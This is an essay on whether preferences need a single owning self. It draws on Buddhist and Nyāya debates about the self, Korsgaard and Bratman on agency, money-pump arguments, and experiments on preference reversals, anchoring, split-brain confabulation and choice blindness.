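Vasubandhu also explains how people can be badly wrong about themselves and still refer to something real when they say "I". He thinks a word refers to the kind of thing people are normally aware of when they apply it. People say "I" when they notice their bodies or their thoughts, so "I" refers to these, even if the speaker believes she is an indivisible soul. This favours Michael over Letheby and Gerrans, because it makes a false belief about the self more like the belief that whales are fish than like a belief in Zeus.

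According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Monima Chadha reads Vasubandhu as wanting to get rid of persons as well as selves. She thinks chariots and armies may be useful fictions, but that the idea of a person plays the same role as the idea of a self and is just as dangerous.

### The Personalists

The Personalists (Pudgalavādins), a Buddhist group, thought that denying the self left nobody to deserve the results of past actions. They relied on a discourse in which the Buddha describes the aggregates as a burden and its bearer as a person, "that sir who has such a name", with a family, a livelihood and a span of life. If this person were simply the aggregates, the burden would be carrying itself. If he were something separate, he would be the self that the Buddha had denied. The Personalists said that he was neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them,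 and that he was ultimately real.

Das gives this seemingly evasive view a reasonable modern interpretation. On his reading, the Personalists believed that persons emerge when aggregates enter into certain relations, and then have properties and causal powers that the aggregates alone cannot explain. Many people hold a similar view about minds and brains.

Vasubandhu replies by asking why people use the word "person". If they use it because they are aware of the aggregates, then by his theory of reference it names only the aggregates. He says "milk" likewise names only the colour, taste and other qualities by which people recognise milk. But words don't always name what prompts them. A doctor who says "measles" on seeing a rash means the infection. Vasubandhu could accept this example, since he infers sense organs from the fact that people see and hear. The Personalists would then need to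 identify something Ruth does that requires a further cause, as the rash does, because her aggregates, working together, could not do it.

### When the parts are no more real than the whole

Candrakīrti, who wrote in about the sixth or seventh century, agreed with the Personalists that a person is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them, but he concluded that analysis finds no person. He belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which follows Nāgārjuna in holding that nothing has a nature independently of everything else. Vasubandhu's analysis stops at momentary events, but a Madhyamaka philosopher would argue that even a pain depends on its causes, on a body and on the concepts that distinguish it from other feelings, and so is no more ultimately real than the person who has it.

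For Vasubandhu, "Ruth wants to leave" is a loose description of events that exist whether or not anyone describes them. Candrakīrti denies that any independent facts underlie such descriptions. On Jonardon Ganeri's reading, Candrakīrti thinks that "I" does not refer to anything, and that people use it to lay claim to experiences, emotions and bodies. On this view, when Ruth says "I want to leave", she is claiming the wish as hers, not reporting that it is present in something called Ruth. Byrnes's woman in bed does something similar when she counts getting up as her desire and staying in bed as a mere urge.

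Ganeri thinks this explains why expecting one's own pain differs from being concerned about somebody else's, and that a theory like Vasubandhu's cannot. Candrakīrti's view has more trouble with error. Suppose a colleague's promotion made Ruth want to leave, but she sincerely says it was the bad managers. Vasubandhu can say that she has misdescribed the causes in her stream. Candrakīrti can appeal only to the ordinary ways people correct one another. Those may be enough, since her friends might well notice that she never complained about the managers before the promotion.

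Jay Garfield, a modern defender of Candrakīrti, reads him as accepting that persons exist, made real by custom and convention. Garfield (2020) adopts a traditional Indian definition of an illusion as something that exists in one way but appears to exist in another. A mirage is a pattern of refracted light that looks like water. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal in length but look unequal, even after you have measured them. Garfield writes, "We exist as persons, but appear to be selves." Ruth is a person, so her preferences can belong to her.

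This position avoids the charge that no-self theorists cannot explain who meets ordinary obligations such as paying rent. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Losing Ourselves*, Garfield believes that the idea of being a self is instinctive and leads to egoism. But Zahavi's doubt about Metzinger applies here too, because if most people think they are only persons, they have no illusion of being a self to lose.

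Unlike Garfield, the philosopher Miri Albahari argues that there really is a witnessing awareness. In *Analytical Buddhism* (2006), she defines the self as a bounded subject that seeks happiness, owns its experiences, thinks its thoughts and carries out its actions. She argues that awareness only appears to be a bounded owner, and that this appearance is constructed as awareness identifies with thoughts and emotions, especially ones that involve desire. On her account, wanting helps to create the impression of somebody who wants. A witness that only observes does not want Ruth to leave or to stay, so it cannot be what holds her preference either. Albahari's claim that such awareness is real also depends heavily on the reports of meditators, so it faces Metzinger's refrigerator-light problem.

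### Desire as the mark of an owner

These Buddhists all faced opponents from the Nyāya school, Hindu philosophers who thought that every living body has an eternal, immaterial self. Their founding text lists desire, aversion, effort, pleasure, pain and knowledge as marks of this self, meaning signs from which we can infer that it exists. Vātsyāyana, an early commentator, explained how the inference works. In slightly condensed form, the reconstruction by Gilani (2018), in *Nyāya on selves*, is:

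1. Desire and aversion require memory and recognition.
2. People have desires and aversions, so they remember and recognise things.
3. If no lasting self had these states, a person's present thoughts would be no more connected with her own earlier thoughts than with other people's.
4. But memory and recognition connect her with her own earlier thoughts as nothing connects her with other people's.
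5. So there are lasting selves that have desires and aversions.

Suppose Ruth dreads this year's audit. To do so, she has to recognise it as the kind of thing that made her miserable last year. Her brother was also miserable last year, at his own firm's audit, but that isn't why she dreads hers. This naturally suggests that a single thing suffered, remembers suffering and now wants to avoid more of it.

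A related Nyāya argument concerns the senses. You see a peach and want it because you once enjoyed the taste of one. No single sense can both see and taste, so the subject who sees must be the subject who tasted. *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux* records the Nyāya comparison of this subject to a spectator who looks through two windows. These arguments are more relevant to preferences than anything in the debate about chariots, because a preference nearly always draws on several experiences, and it is hard to see how it could unless they all belonged to one thing.

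Gilani believes in selves but rejects the third premise. Information could pass along a series without anything lasting from one end to the other. Buddhists say that each momentary event passes it to the next, and a materialist will say that a brain stores it. In Das's illustration of Vasubandhu's version, someone eating a raspberry sorbet notes that it is purple and crunchy. This leaves a trace, which reproduces itself from moment to moment until it gives rise to a conscious memory. Last year's audit left a trace like this in Ruth's stream but not in her brother's. Buddhists answer the peach argument in a similar way, saying that a present desire can have both a sight and an old taste among its causes without a spectator behind them.

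Nyāya philosophers reply that causal continuity is too broad an account of memory. If Yajñadatta tells Devadatta about blowing out the candles on his own fifth birthday, Devadatta may years later seem to remember blowing them out himself. His apparent memory resembles the original experience and comes from it, but he doesn't actually remember the experience, because it was Yajñadatta's. The Nyāya philosophers therefore ask who a memory belongs to if there is no self.

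Vasubandhu answers that owning is a kind of causing. Caitra owns a cow because the events that make up Caitra cause changes in the events that make up the cow, although ultimately neither Caitra nor the cow is a single thing. A memory belongs to Caitra because his stream has the right causal connections to it. Vasubandhu accepts that only some connections count, but it is difficult to say which without assuming the boundary between people that he is trying to explain. He could say that connections are much denser within one life than between two, and that the boundary lies where they become sparse. This would make the boundary a matter of degree, which is awkward for a theory of real owners but not for a theory on which "person" is a useful name.

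Even if the Nyāya argument succeeded, the self it established would not be a very good holder for Ruth's preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Nyāya self has desires only when it is in contact with a mind, senses and a body. It loses them temporarily in sleep and permanently in liberation, when it enters what one scholar called "an insentient stone-like condition". It also stays the same when its desires change, so it is hard to see how it could take part in wanting. Kumārila, of the rival Mīmāṃsā school, did better by comparing the self to gold, which remains gold when a jeweller turns a necklace into earrings. But on either theory, the embodied person is the most plausible holder of the preference.

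Vasubandhu's opponents also asked why anyone would plan for the future if there is no self. Saving for retirement seems to make sense only if the same person will later spend the money. Vasubandhu replied that people act on thoughts such as "I would be happy", and that "I" in these thoughts refers to the aggregates. As evidence, he said that when people love themselves, they love the aggregates. Das finds this circular. A Nyāya philosopher would say that people love a lasting self. Vasubandhu replies that self-love comes from mistaking the aggregates for a lasting self, which already assumes that there isn't one.

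### Suffering without an owner

If self-love rests on a mistake, correcting the mistake might change what people want. Vasubandhu thought this had happened to bodhisattvas, people who delay their own enlightenment to relieve the suffering of others. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva argued that it ought to happen to everyone. People guard against their own future suffering although it does not hurt them now, so he concluded that I should not ignore a stranger's pain just because it doesn't hurt me. If I object that the future sufferer will be me, he replies that the one who dies is not the one who is reborn. He also rejects the objection that each sufferer should look after itself. In the verse that the Tsadra Foundation translates with a commentary, he points out that the hand helps the foot although the foot's pain is not the hand's.

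His more general argument denies that suffering has owners at all:

1. A series or a collection, such as an army, is not a real thing.
2. A person is only a series and a collection, so no suffering really belongs to anybody.
3. Suffering calls for prevention because it is suffering, not because of whose it is.
4. So if there is reason to prevent any suffering, there is the same reason to prevent all of it.

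Śāntideva considers the objection that if nobody suffers, there is no reason to prevent suffering. He replies that we must prevent all of it or none, since if suffering has no owners, there is no ground for preventing only some. This establishes that we have equal reason to prevent everyone's suffering, but we might have no reason to prevent any. The commentary adds that, although there is ultimately no self, everyone conventionally tries to avoid suffering. This explains why nobody wants to choose "none", but it does not show that wanting to avoid one's own suffering is a reason to relieve other people's.

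In 1998 the scholar Paul Williams argued that Śāntideva's reasoning undermines the bodhisattva's project. In conventional truth, there are persons, and Ruth's toothache is hers and not her brother's. In ultimate truth, there are no persons, so nobody can help or be helped. A follower of Vasubandhu can avoid this problem by saying that pains are bad in themselves, because he thinks pains exist ultimately even though sufferers do not. Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that pains don't exist ultimately either. He would have to argue at the conventional level that custom limits people's concern too narrowly and that they could train themselves to extend it. That is reasonable, but someone who believes in selves could make the same argument.

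The argument also works less well for preferences than for pain. Someone can believe that a pain is bad no matter who has it. But Ruth wants to leave the firm herself, and nobody else can satisfy that preference by resigning. Her preference is about her, so ignoring whose it is would mean ignoring what she wants. A Buddhist can take "Ruth" to be a name for a stream of aggregates, but the preference is still about that particular stream.

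Śāntideva may not have written the verses about ownerless suffering. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) note that an anonymous editor appears to have added them to his text later. Harris observes in *Altruism in the Charnel Ground* that the surrounding chapter consists mostly of meditations, and the passage may have served more as an exercise than as a proof. An exercise succeeds if it changes the people who practise it, and the evidence that this one does is mixed at best. A study of Tibetan monks found that denying the self had not made them less afraid of death.

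## The case for a single agent who holds the preferences

A Buddhist might say that Ruth's caution and her boredom take turns in control, in which case they need not favor the same choice. But Ruth has only one body, and she can't both post her resignation letter and leave it in the drawer. Several philosophers argue from facts like this that she is a single agent. They can grant that she has no soul and that Hume was right that introspection reveals no self, because on their view her unity comes from having to act.

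### One body to act with

*Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (Korsgaard, 1989) responds to the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a person's existence amounts to a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. Korsgaard supposes he is right that no deep fact makes a person the same subject of experience from one year to the next, but argues that the person still has practical reasons to regard herself as one agent.

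One reason to think a single agent holds the preferences is that conflicting motives must be resolved before a body can do anything. Korsgaard asks us to imagine that the two halves of a brain, with the nerves between them cut, disagree about what to do and each send their own orders to the limbs. Unless the halves agree, neither achieves anything. This happened to one patient, who tried to hug his wife with one hand while shoving her away with the other. Outside the laboratory, the two halves usually coordinate. If the left half turns the neck to look at something, the right half feels the tug and looks too. Korsgaard concludes that the parts of a mind need to communicate in order to act together, and that they can do so without a common subject behind them.

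The other reason comes from what it is like to decide. Even if her strongest desire always determines what Ruth decides, she can't deliberate by waiting to see which desire that is. She has to weigh her desires by some principle, such as never resigning without another offer. In Korsgaard's view, identifying with such a principle unifies her as an agent.

This might give Ruth unity only for an afternoon, since one body could contain a succession of agents. Korsgaard replies that most of what people care about takes longer than that. Someone who chooses a career or keeps up a friendship already identifies with her future. Korsgaard reverses the usual assumption that people lead one life because they are one person: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Parfit had compared a person to a nation, which is only its citizens living together in certain ways. Korsgaard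 prefers the comparison to a state, which a nation becomes when its people adopt a way of settling conflicts and planning together.

Korsgaard shows that a human body needs some way of reaching decisions, but not that those decisions will fit a single ranking of preferences. In the comparison with a state, the state has one government at a time, but it can reverse its policy after every election, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

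A sceptic can also object that from the deliberative standpoint it is only *as if* someone stands above the desires and chooses. Byrnes explains this impression as an error in the brain's model of itself. Korsgaard answers that calling it an illusion assumes that explaining actions takes priority over choosing them, which is the point in dispute. This is a good answer to someone who tells Ruth to stop regarding herself as the author of her choices, since she can't decide anything without regarding herself that way. It doesn't help an observer who wants to know whether the best forecast of Ruth's behaviour would mention a self, because Korsgaard assigns prediction to the explanatory standpoint.

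### Plans

If Ruth decides in March to leave her firm in June, the decision settles whether she will go, gives her new problems, such as finding a cheaper flat, and rules out signing up for its autumn training course. Wanting to leave does none of this. She can want both to leave and to stay, but she can't sensibly intend both. Metapsychology's review of Michael Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* identifies this contrast as central to his theory. Another reviewer, Millgram, adds that on this theory a plan governs a person's later conduct unless she has a special reason to drop it.

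The American philosopher Bratman wants to explain how people govern themselves without supposing that someone inside them is in charge. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he argues that plans connect a person's actions across time because the plans refer to one another. Suppose a candidate works out in the morning how she will answer a difficult question at an evening interview. In the morning she expects to fill in the details later, and in the evening she sees herself as carrying out what she decided earlier. Bratman compares this to two people who act together, each intending to do so partly by way of the other's intention. He admits that the parallel is partial, because only the earlier intention can influence the later one.

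Bratman's most useful example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he thinks neither outweighs the other. He decides to stay, but later changes his mind and goes to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself both times. But Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less fully over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

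Ruth's wish for security and her wish for a change may be no easier to compare. If so, a plan to leave in June would settle what she does but not which option she prefers. She could be one agent in Bratman's sense for years and never have a complete ranking of her options.

Critics can ask why the young man should keep to a plan when the alternative is no worse. Bratman concedes that his earlier argument from the function of intentions doesn't answer this, and he offers the comparison with acting together as further support. That comparison explains why someone who values governing herself over time would stick to her plans, but it gives other people little reason to. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, doubts Bratman's claim that there is an imperative to maintain one's identity through time. He also points out that an addict can hate his addiction and still plan carefully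 around it. The addict's intentions are stable but don't express what he stands for, so the stability of a plan doesn't show whose preference it serves.

### Three trades

Decision theorists argue more directly for a single ranking, on the grounds that anyone without one can be exploited. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets out the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a story from 1955. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the title is better and the pay only slightly lower. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is too large to ignore. She starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange.

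| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | Much better pay | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | A better title for slightly less pay | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | A better title for slightly less pay | $60 |

She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again. If her preferences had been transitive, she would have refused at least one of the trades.

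A candidate who knew what the dean was planning would do better. She could see that she would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she would take C in the first trade and stop. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let her keep A for good if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses that too, he offers C. Accepting any offer ends the matter, and if she refuses all three, she keeps A for nothing. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. At the middle offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between A for $20 and B, and she prefers A even at that price. So she pays $20 to keep something she could have kept for nothing, even though she knew the whole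 arrangement in advance.

A planner of Bratman's kind seems to have a way out, since she could resolve to refuse every offer and then do so. Gustafsson rejects this because he thinks that what is rational now depends only on the options still open. Once she has refused two offers, C is available and she prefers it to A, so keeping her resolution would mean acting against her preference. Someone who thinks that past decisions have authority of their own will not be persuaded. On her view, plans can partly take the place of a consistent ranking.

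The argument is about what rationality requires, so it can't show that people's actual preferences are free of cycles. It also assumes that one agent makes all the trades. If three people with different tastes had each made one of them, each would have paid $20 for a contract they preferred, and nobody would have been irrational. The $60 is a loss only to someone who pays for all three trades. Ruth's shifting motives share the same money and the same body, which is a reason to avoid losing money this way even if she is not unified to begin with.

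### Choosing one bet and paying more for another

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested whether people's preferences are consistent. They gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets of about equal average value. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose the bet they would rather play, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet.

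Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the two questions led the students to reason differently. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. When they choose between two bets, the chance of winning matters more. In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of a selling price, and reversals became less common but did not disappear. A third used a roulette wheel and real winnings, with long individual instructions and three chances to answer each question. Of its 14 students, 6 reversed every time they chose the safe bet and 5 did so sometimes.

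The experimenters interviewed those 11. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more changed one after the experimenter explained how she could use their answers to take money from them. Two refused to change anything. In one published transcript, the student had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but said he would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter, Sarah Lichtenstein, sold him the long shot for 550 points, exchanged it for the safe bet, and bought that back for 401, which left her 149 points ahead. He laughed and agreed that the pattern "ain't so good", but when Lichtenstein pressed him to fix it, he said he would still be happier playing the safe bet and that a lower price for the long shot would not be honest.

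Random error would have produced reversals equally often in both directions, so the results are strong evidence against a fixed ranking that people consult when asked. They are weaker evidence against a single agent, because one person may use two rough methods for two kinds of question. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that such shortcuts may save enough effort to be worth the occasional inconsistency.

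### Prices from nowhere

In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), people's prices looked orderly but had an arbitrary starting point. In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

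Ariely and colleagues think that people start with only a range of acceptable prices for a product. An irrelevant number, such as the digits of their social security number, can determine where in that range their first answer falls, and later answers then have to fit the first. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average wine can't easily offer less for a better one. If she remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity, she would never violate it, and a money pump would fail against her even though her prices started from an arbitrary number. So even perfectly consistent choices are weak evidence that somebody had a ranking before making them.

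Many economists reply that experience and markets remove such effects, because traders whose inconsistent preferences can be exploited lose money until they learn better, and because people know roughly what ordinary goods are worth to them. In response, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise and then say, over nine rounds, how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. People first asked about a payment of 50 cents went on to demand about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents demanded about 40. The researchers reported that experience with the noise did not shrink the effect and that markets did not necessarily do so either.

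The size of the effect for ordinary products is in more doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used the same method in a laboratory with similar goods. In the original study, the correlation between the arbitrary number and the price people named ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. When the new study asked for selling prices, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. When it asked for buying prices, the correlations were close to zero. It found no effect on the prices people put on lotteries.

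Reviews of the whole literature fall between these results. *Anchoring in Economics*, Maniadis and colleagues' analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect on prices, smaller than early studies had suggested, and real money made no clear difference to it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers judgements of many kinds, found a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the number was random or when people had an incentive to answer well. The two reviews differ on incentives, but neither suggests that a random number can usually triple what someone will pay. So the keyboard experiment is poor evidence that people have no preferences of their own about ordinary goods. The reversals are harder to dismiss, since they persisted when the winnings were real and after people had the problem explained to them.

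### The rational agent inside the human being

Behavioural economists accept that people make these kinds of mistakes, but many still want to advise governments and employers. A common proposal is to work out what someone would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control, and to help her get that. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this proposal treats a human being as a faultless rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They thought psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent.

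Suppose Joe takes cake when cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when fruit is. To help him, an adviser has to say which he really prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden ask what mistake Joe has made. He may know everything about cake and fruit, reason perfectly, and simply feel more like cake when he sees it first. If so, his choices would still depend on what is in front even after any errors in his reasoning were corrected. An adviser who expects to find a stable preference behind those choices is assuming that one exists.

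The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that the proposal doesn't need an inner agent. An optician can say how well Ruth would see with glasses without supposing that she has a perfect eye behind the faulty one, and an economist can say what she would choose if somebody corrected her arithmetic. This is a fair answer when there is a definite mistake to correct, but it helps less with Joe, because nobody has identified one. The economist Douglas Bernheim has defended a more modest method. He would set aside only choices that rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding, and where the remaining choices conflict, he would accept that they don't settle which option is better. This avoids assuming a hidden ranking but sometimes leaves him with nothing to recommend. Sugden would rather give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent.

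### Consistency as something people learn

Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, takes a position between these critics and the economists they criticise. In his 2005 book *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science*, he accepts Dennett's view that selves are the products of storytelling. He doesn't think a human organism is naturally an economic agent, because its motives compete and its wants change too much over a lifetime. An insect fits the theory better because its goals hardly vary. But humans depend on cooperation, and people whose stories about themselves keep changing are hard to cooperate with. So people reward each other for keeping to a story and penalise each other for departing from it, which is a form of the mindshaping that Hohwy and Michael describe. Over time, this makes people consistent enough for economists to treat them as agents, at least where the pressure is strong.

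This account fits the interviews about bets, where most of the students revised their answers to be consistent once somebody pointed out the inconsistency. It also explains why economic models might work well for professional traders and badly for undergraduates facing an unfamiliar question. But social pressure can't be the only source of consistency. The business students made their prices fit together even though nobody was checking, apparently because they remembered what they had already said.

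Ross's account also allows Ruth to be more than one agent. Her employer expects her to be careful and her friends expect her to be restless, and each might hold her to a different story. As long as her employer and friends don't discuss her with each other, neither has any reason to make her reconcile the two stories.

### Whose preferences count

If there is no inner owner, anyone who wants to respect Ruth's preferences still has to decide what to go by. They could go by what the organism does, which other people can observe. This is close to Samuelson's idea that choices define preferences. But the student chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot, so his behaviour supports opposite answers about which bet he preferred.

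Another candidate is Ruth's self-account. But if her preferences were whatever she said they were, she could never be mistaken about them. Experiments on choice blindness have found that people sometimes explain and defend a choice they did not make, and on this view the preference they describe would be theirs simply because they had described it.

The remaining candidate is whatever Ruth would endorse on reflection. Korsgaard, citing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, says that a desire is more truly someone's own if she has examined and accepted it than if it merely arose in her. This would rule out the addict's craving, and it would let Ruth discover that she had only been repeating what her family thought about steady jobs. But reflection need not produce one answer. Two of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed heard the full case against their pattern of choices and still insisted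 that the pattern was how they felt.

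## Do people's accounts of their choices report the real causes?

Ruth tells one friend that bad managers are driving her out. If the real cause is a colleague's promotion, her account is wrong, but theories of the self differ on how much that matters. If, as Dennett argued in 1992, her answer can settle what her reason is, then fitting the rest of her story matters more than matching an event in her brain. If the self consists of the inner causes of her behaviour, as Hohwy and Michael hold, a self-model that got those causes badly wrong would keep making bad predictions, and Ruth would have to revise it. Widespread, uncorrected error is therefore easier to explain if people invent their selves than if they infer them.

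A predictive model learns from repetition. Someone who has left a hundred parties early has plenty of evidence about how sociable she is, but Ruth has only one resignation to learn from. Hohwy and Michael's theory therefore implies that people should describe their lasting traits more accurately than the causes of a particular act. Hohwy and Michael also cite research suggesting that children learn to explain their feelings, as in "I was sad because my balloon flew away", by talking over past events with adults. If so, people may explain single acts partly by applying what others have taught them about what usually causes what.

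### Patients with a divided brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech and the right hand, and receives whatever appears to the right of the point they are looking at. The right half controls the left hand and receives whatever appears to the left. After the surgery, an experimenter can therefore show a picture to only one half of a patient's brain.

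In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. They then asked him to point to related pictures in a set that he could see in full. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that produced this answer had received no information about snow. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* describes another test, in which he stood up in response to a command that only his right hemisphere had received, and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Gazzaniga concluded that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that produces an explanation for whatever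 the person does. Dennett relied on patients like P.S. when he described the brain as a storyteller.

The woman who said she had got up for a soda, and then fetched one, seems to support Velleman as well. She was wrong about why she had stood up, but she then did what she had said, perhaps because she had said it. However, this is a single anecdote, and the textbook version, in Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, ends when a patient who sees the command "Walk" says he is going into the house to get a Coke. Nobody knows what the woman would have done if she had given a different explanation. She may have fetched the soda because she had told an experimenter she was going for one and would have found it awkward to come back without it.

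The interpreter hypothesis assumes that the speaking half of the brain does not know what the other half saw. *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) questioned this after extensive tests on two patients. As expected, the patients could not compare a shape on the left with a shape on the right. But they could say whether something was present anywhere in view, and they reported where and what it was with accuracy well above chance. They did equally well answering with either hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

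Researchers from both sides of the dispute then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that perception is largely split and that control of action stays partly unified, but thought the evidence insufficient to decide whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. They suggested that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant only that they could not identify or name what was there. Gazzaniga explains the unity by cross-cueing, in which one half of the brain makes a slight movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, and the other half detects it. Two perceivers who had shared a body for years might learn to appear to be one in this way.

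Newer results favour the older view. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), including Gazzaniga, tested four patients. Surgeons had cut the corpus callosum completely in three of them and left about a centimetre in the fourth, BT. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to show the place on either the same hand or the other one. Guessing would succeed 20% to 25% of the time.

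| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm remains | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Apart from TJ's, these results come from very few trials, and NR copied patterns of coloured blocks equally well with both hands, which most patients with a full cut cannot do. His family said he regularly practised similar tasks. When TJ held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, though she could locate touches on that hand by pointing with its thumb. When her right hand failed to arrange the blocks even into a square, she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly, so her vision was fine and she had sincerely given the wrong cause.

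Split-brain patients confabulate, whoever is right about their consciousness. But the operation deprived them of information that the two halves of an intact brain normally share. When these patients cannot find out why they acted, their sensible guesses are weak evidence about how people who could find out explain their own actions.

### Influences that nobody mentions

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that healthy people are in much the same position. They reviewed experiments in which people did not notice something that influenced them, did not notice that their response had changed, or noticed both and missed the connection. In the best-known experiment, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. According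 to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the position of the pair they had chosen, and nearly everybody denied its influence when the researchers asked directly. People talked instead about things like the knit or the weave.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the rate of the expected answer rose from about 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the word pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

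Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked what caused their response apply a theory about what usually produces such a response, rather than looking inward, so they are accurate when the real cause is an obvious one. If so, an outsider who knows the situation should guess the causes about as well as the person herself. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and judge her. The file varied in details such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at an interview. The women's reports of how much each detail had affected them resembled the guesses of other women who had read only a description of the task. Their reports were mostly inaccurate, except about their judgments of the applicant's intelligence.

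Critics soon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several supporting studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the women did have access to what had influenced them. They recommended studying the conditions under which people have such access instead of asking whether they have any.

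The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks have a different criticism of the stocking experiment, which is that position may have affected choices only through the order in which people examined the stockings. Suppose a shopper works from left to right, keeps a favourite in mind, and switches half the time when the next pair seems just as good. The four pairs would then win 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50% of the time, which is not far from the actual results. Such a shopper would be right to deny that she chose a pair because it was on the right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics about the stocking case misunderstand what introspection is supposed to report. This defence is good but limited. A shopper who says the last pair had a better knit may be right about how it seemed to her, but she is wrong that the stockings differed, because they were identical.

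These experiments mostly concern influences that nobody would offer as a reason, such as a word learned ten minutes earlier. People miss such influences, but that doesn't show they are always ignorant of their reasons. If Ruth spent an evening comparing salaries before writing her letter, the experiments don't suggest that she is wrong to give pay as a reason. But the promotion could have made her notice the managers' faults more without her ever thinking of it as a reason.

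### Defending a choice one did not make

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a way to be sure that someone's explanation of a choice was false. In 2005, they and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each. On some trials, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. On three of the 15, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed 13% of these switches at once, and no more than about a quarter even counting people who said afterwards that something had seemed odd.

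When the photographs were switched, most people explained a choice they had not made, which the researchers called choice blindness. One participant said he liked earrings, though only the woman he had turned down was wearing them. Judges found few differences in specificity, emotion or certainty between explanations of switched and unswitched photographs. Occasionally people mentioned a feature of the face they had picked, such as a smile, while looking at a woman who was not smiling, so their explanations sometimes included part of the original reason.

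Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick in a supermarket in 2010, with 180 shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas from jars with a lid at each end. Shoppers detected fewer than a third of the switches. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half of the switches.

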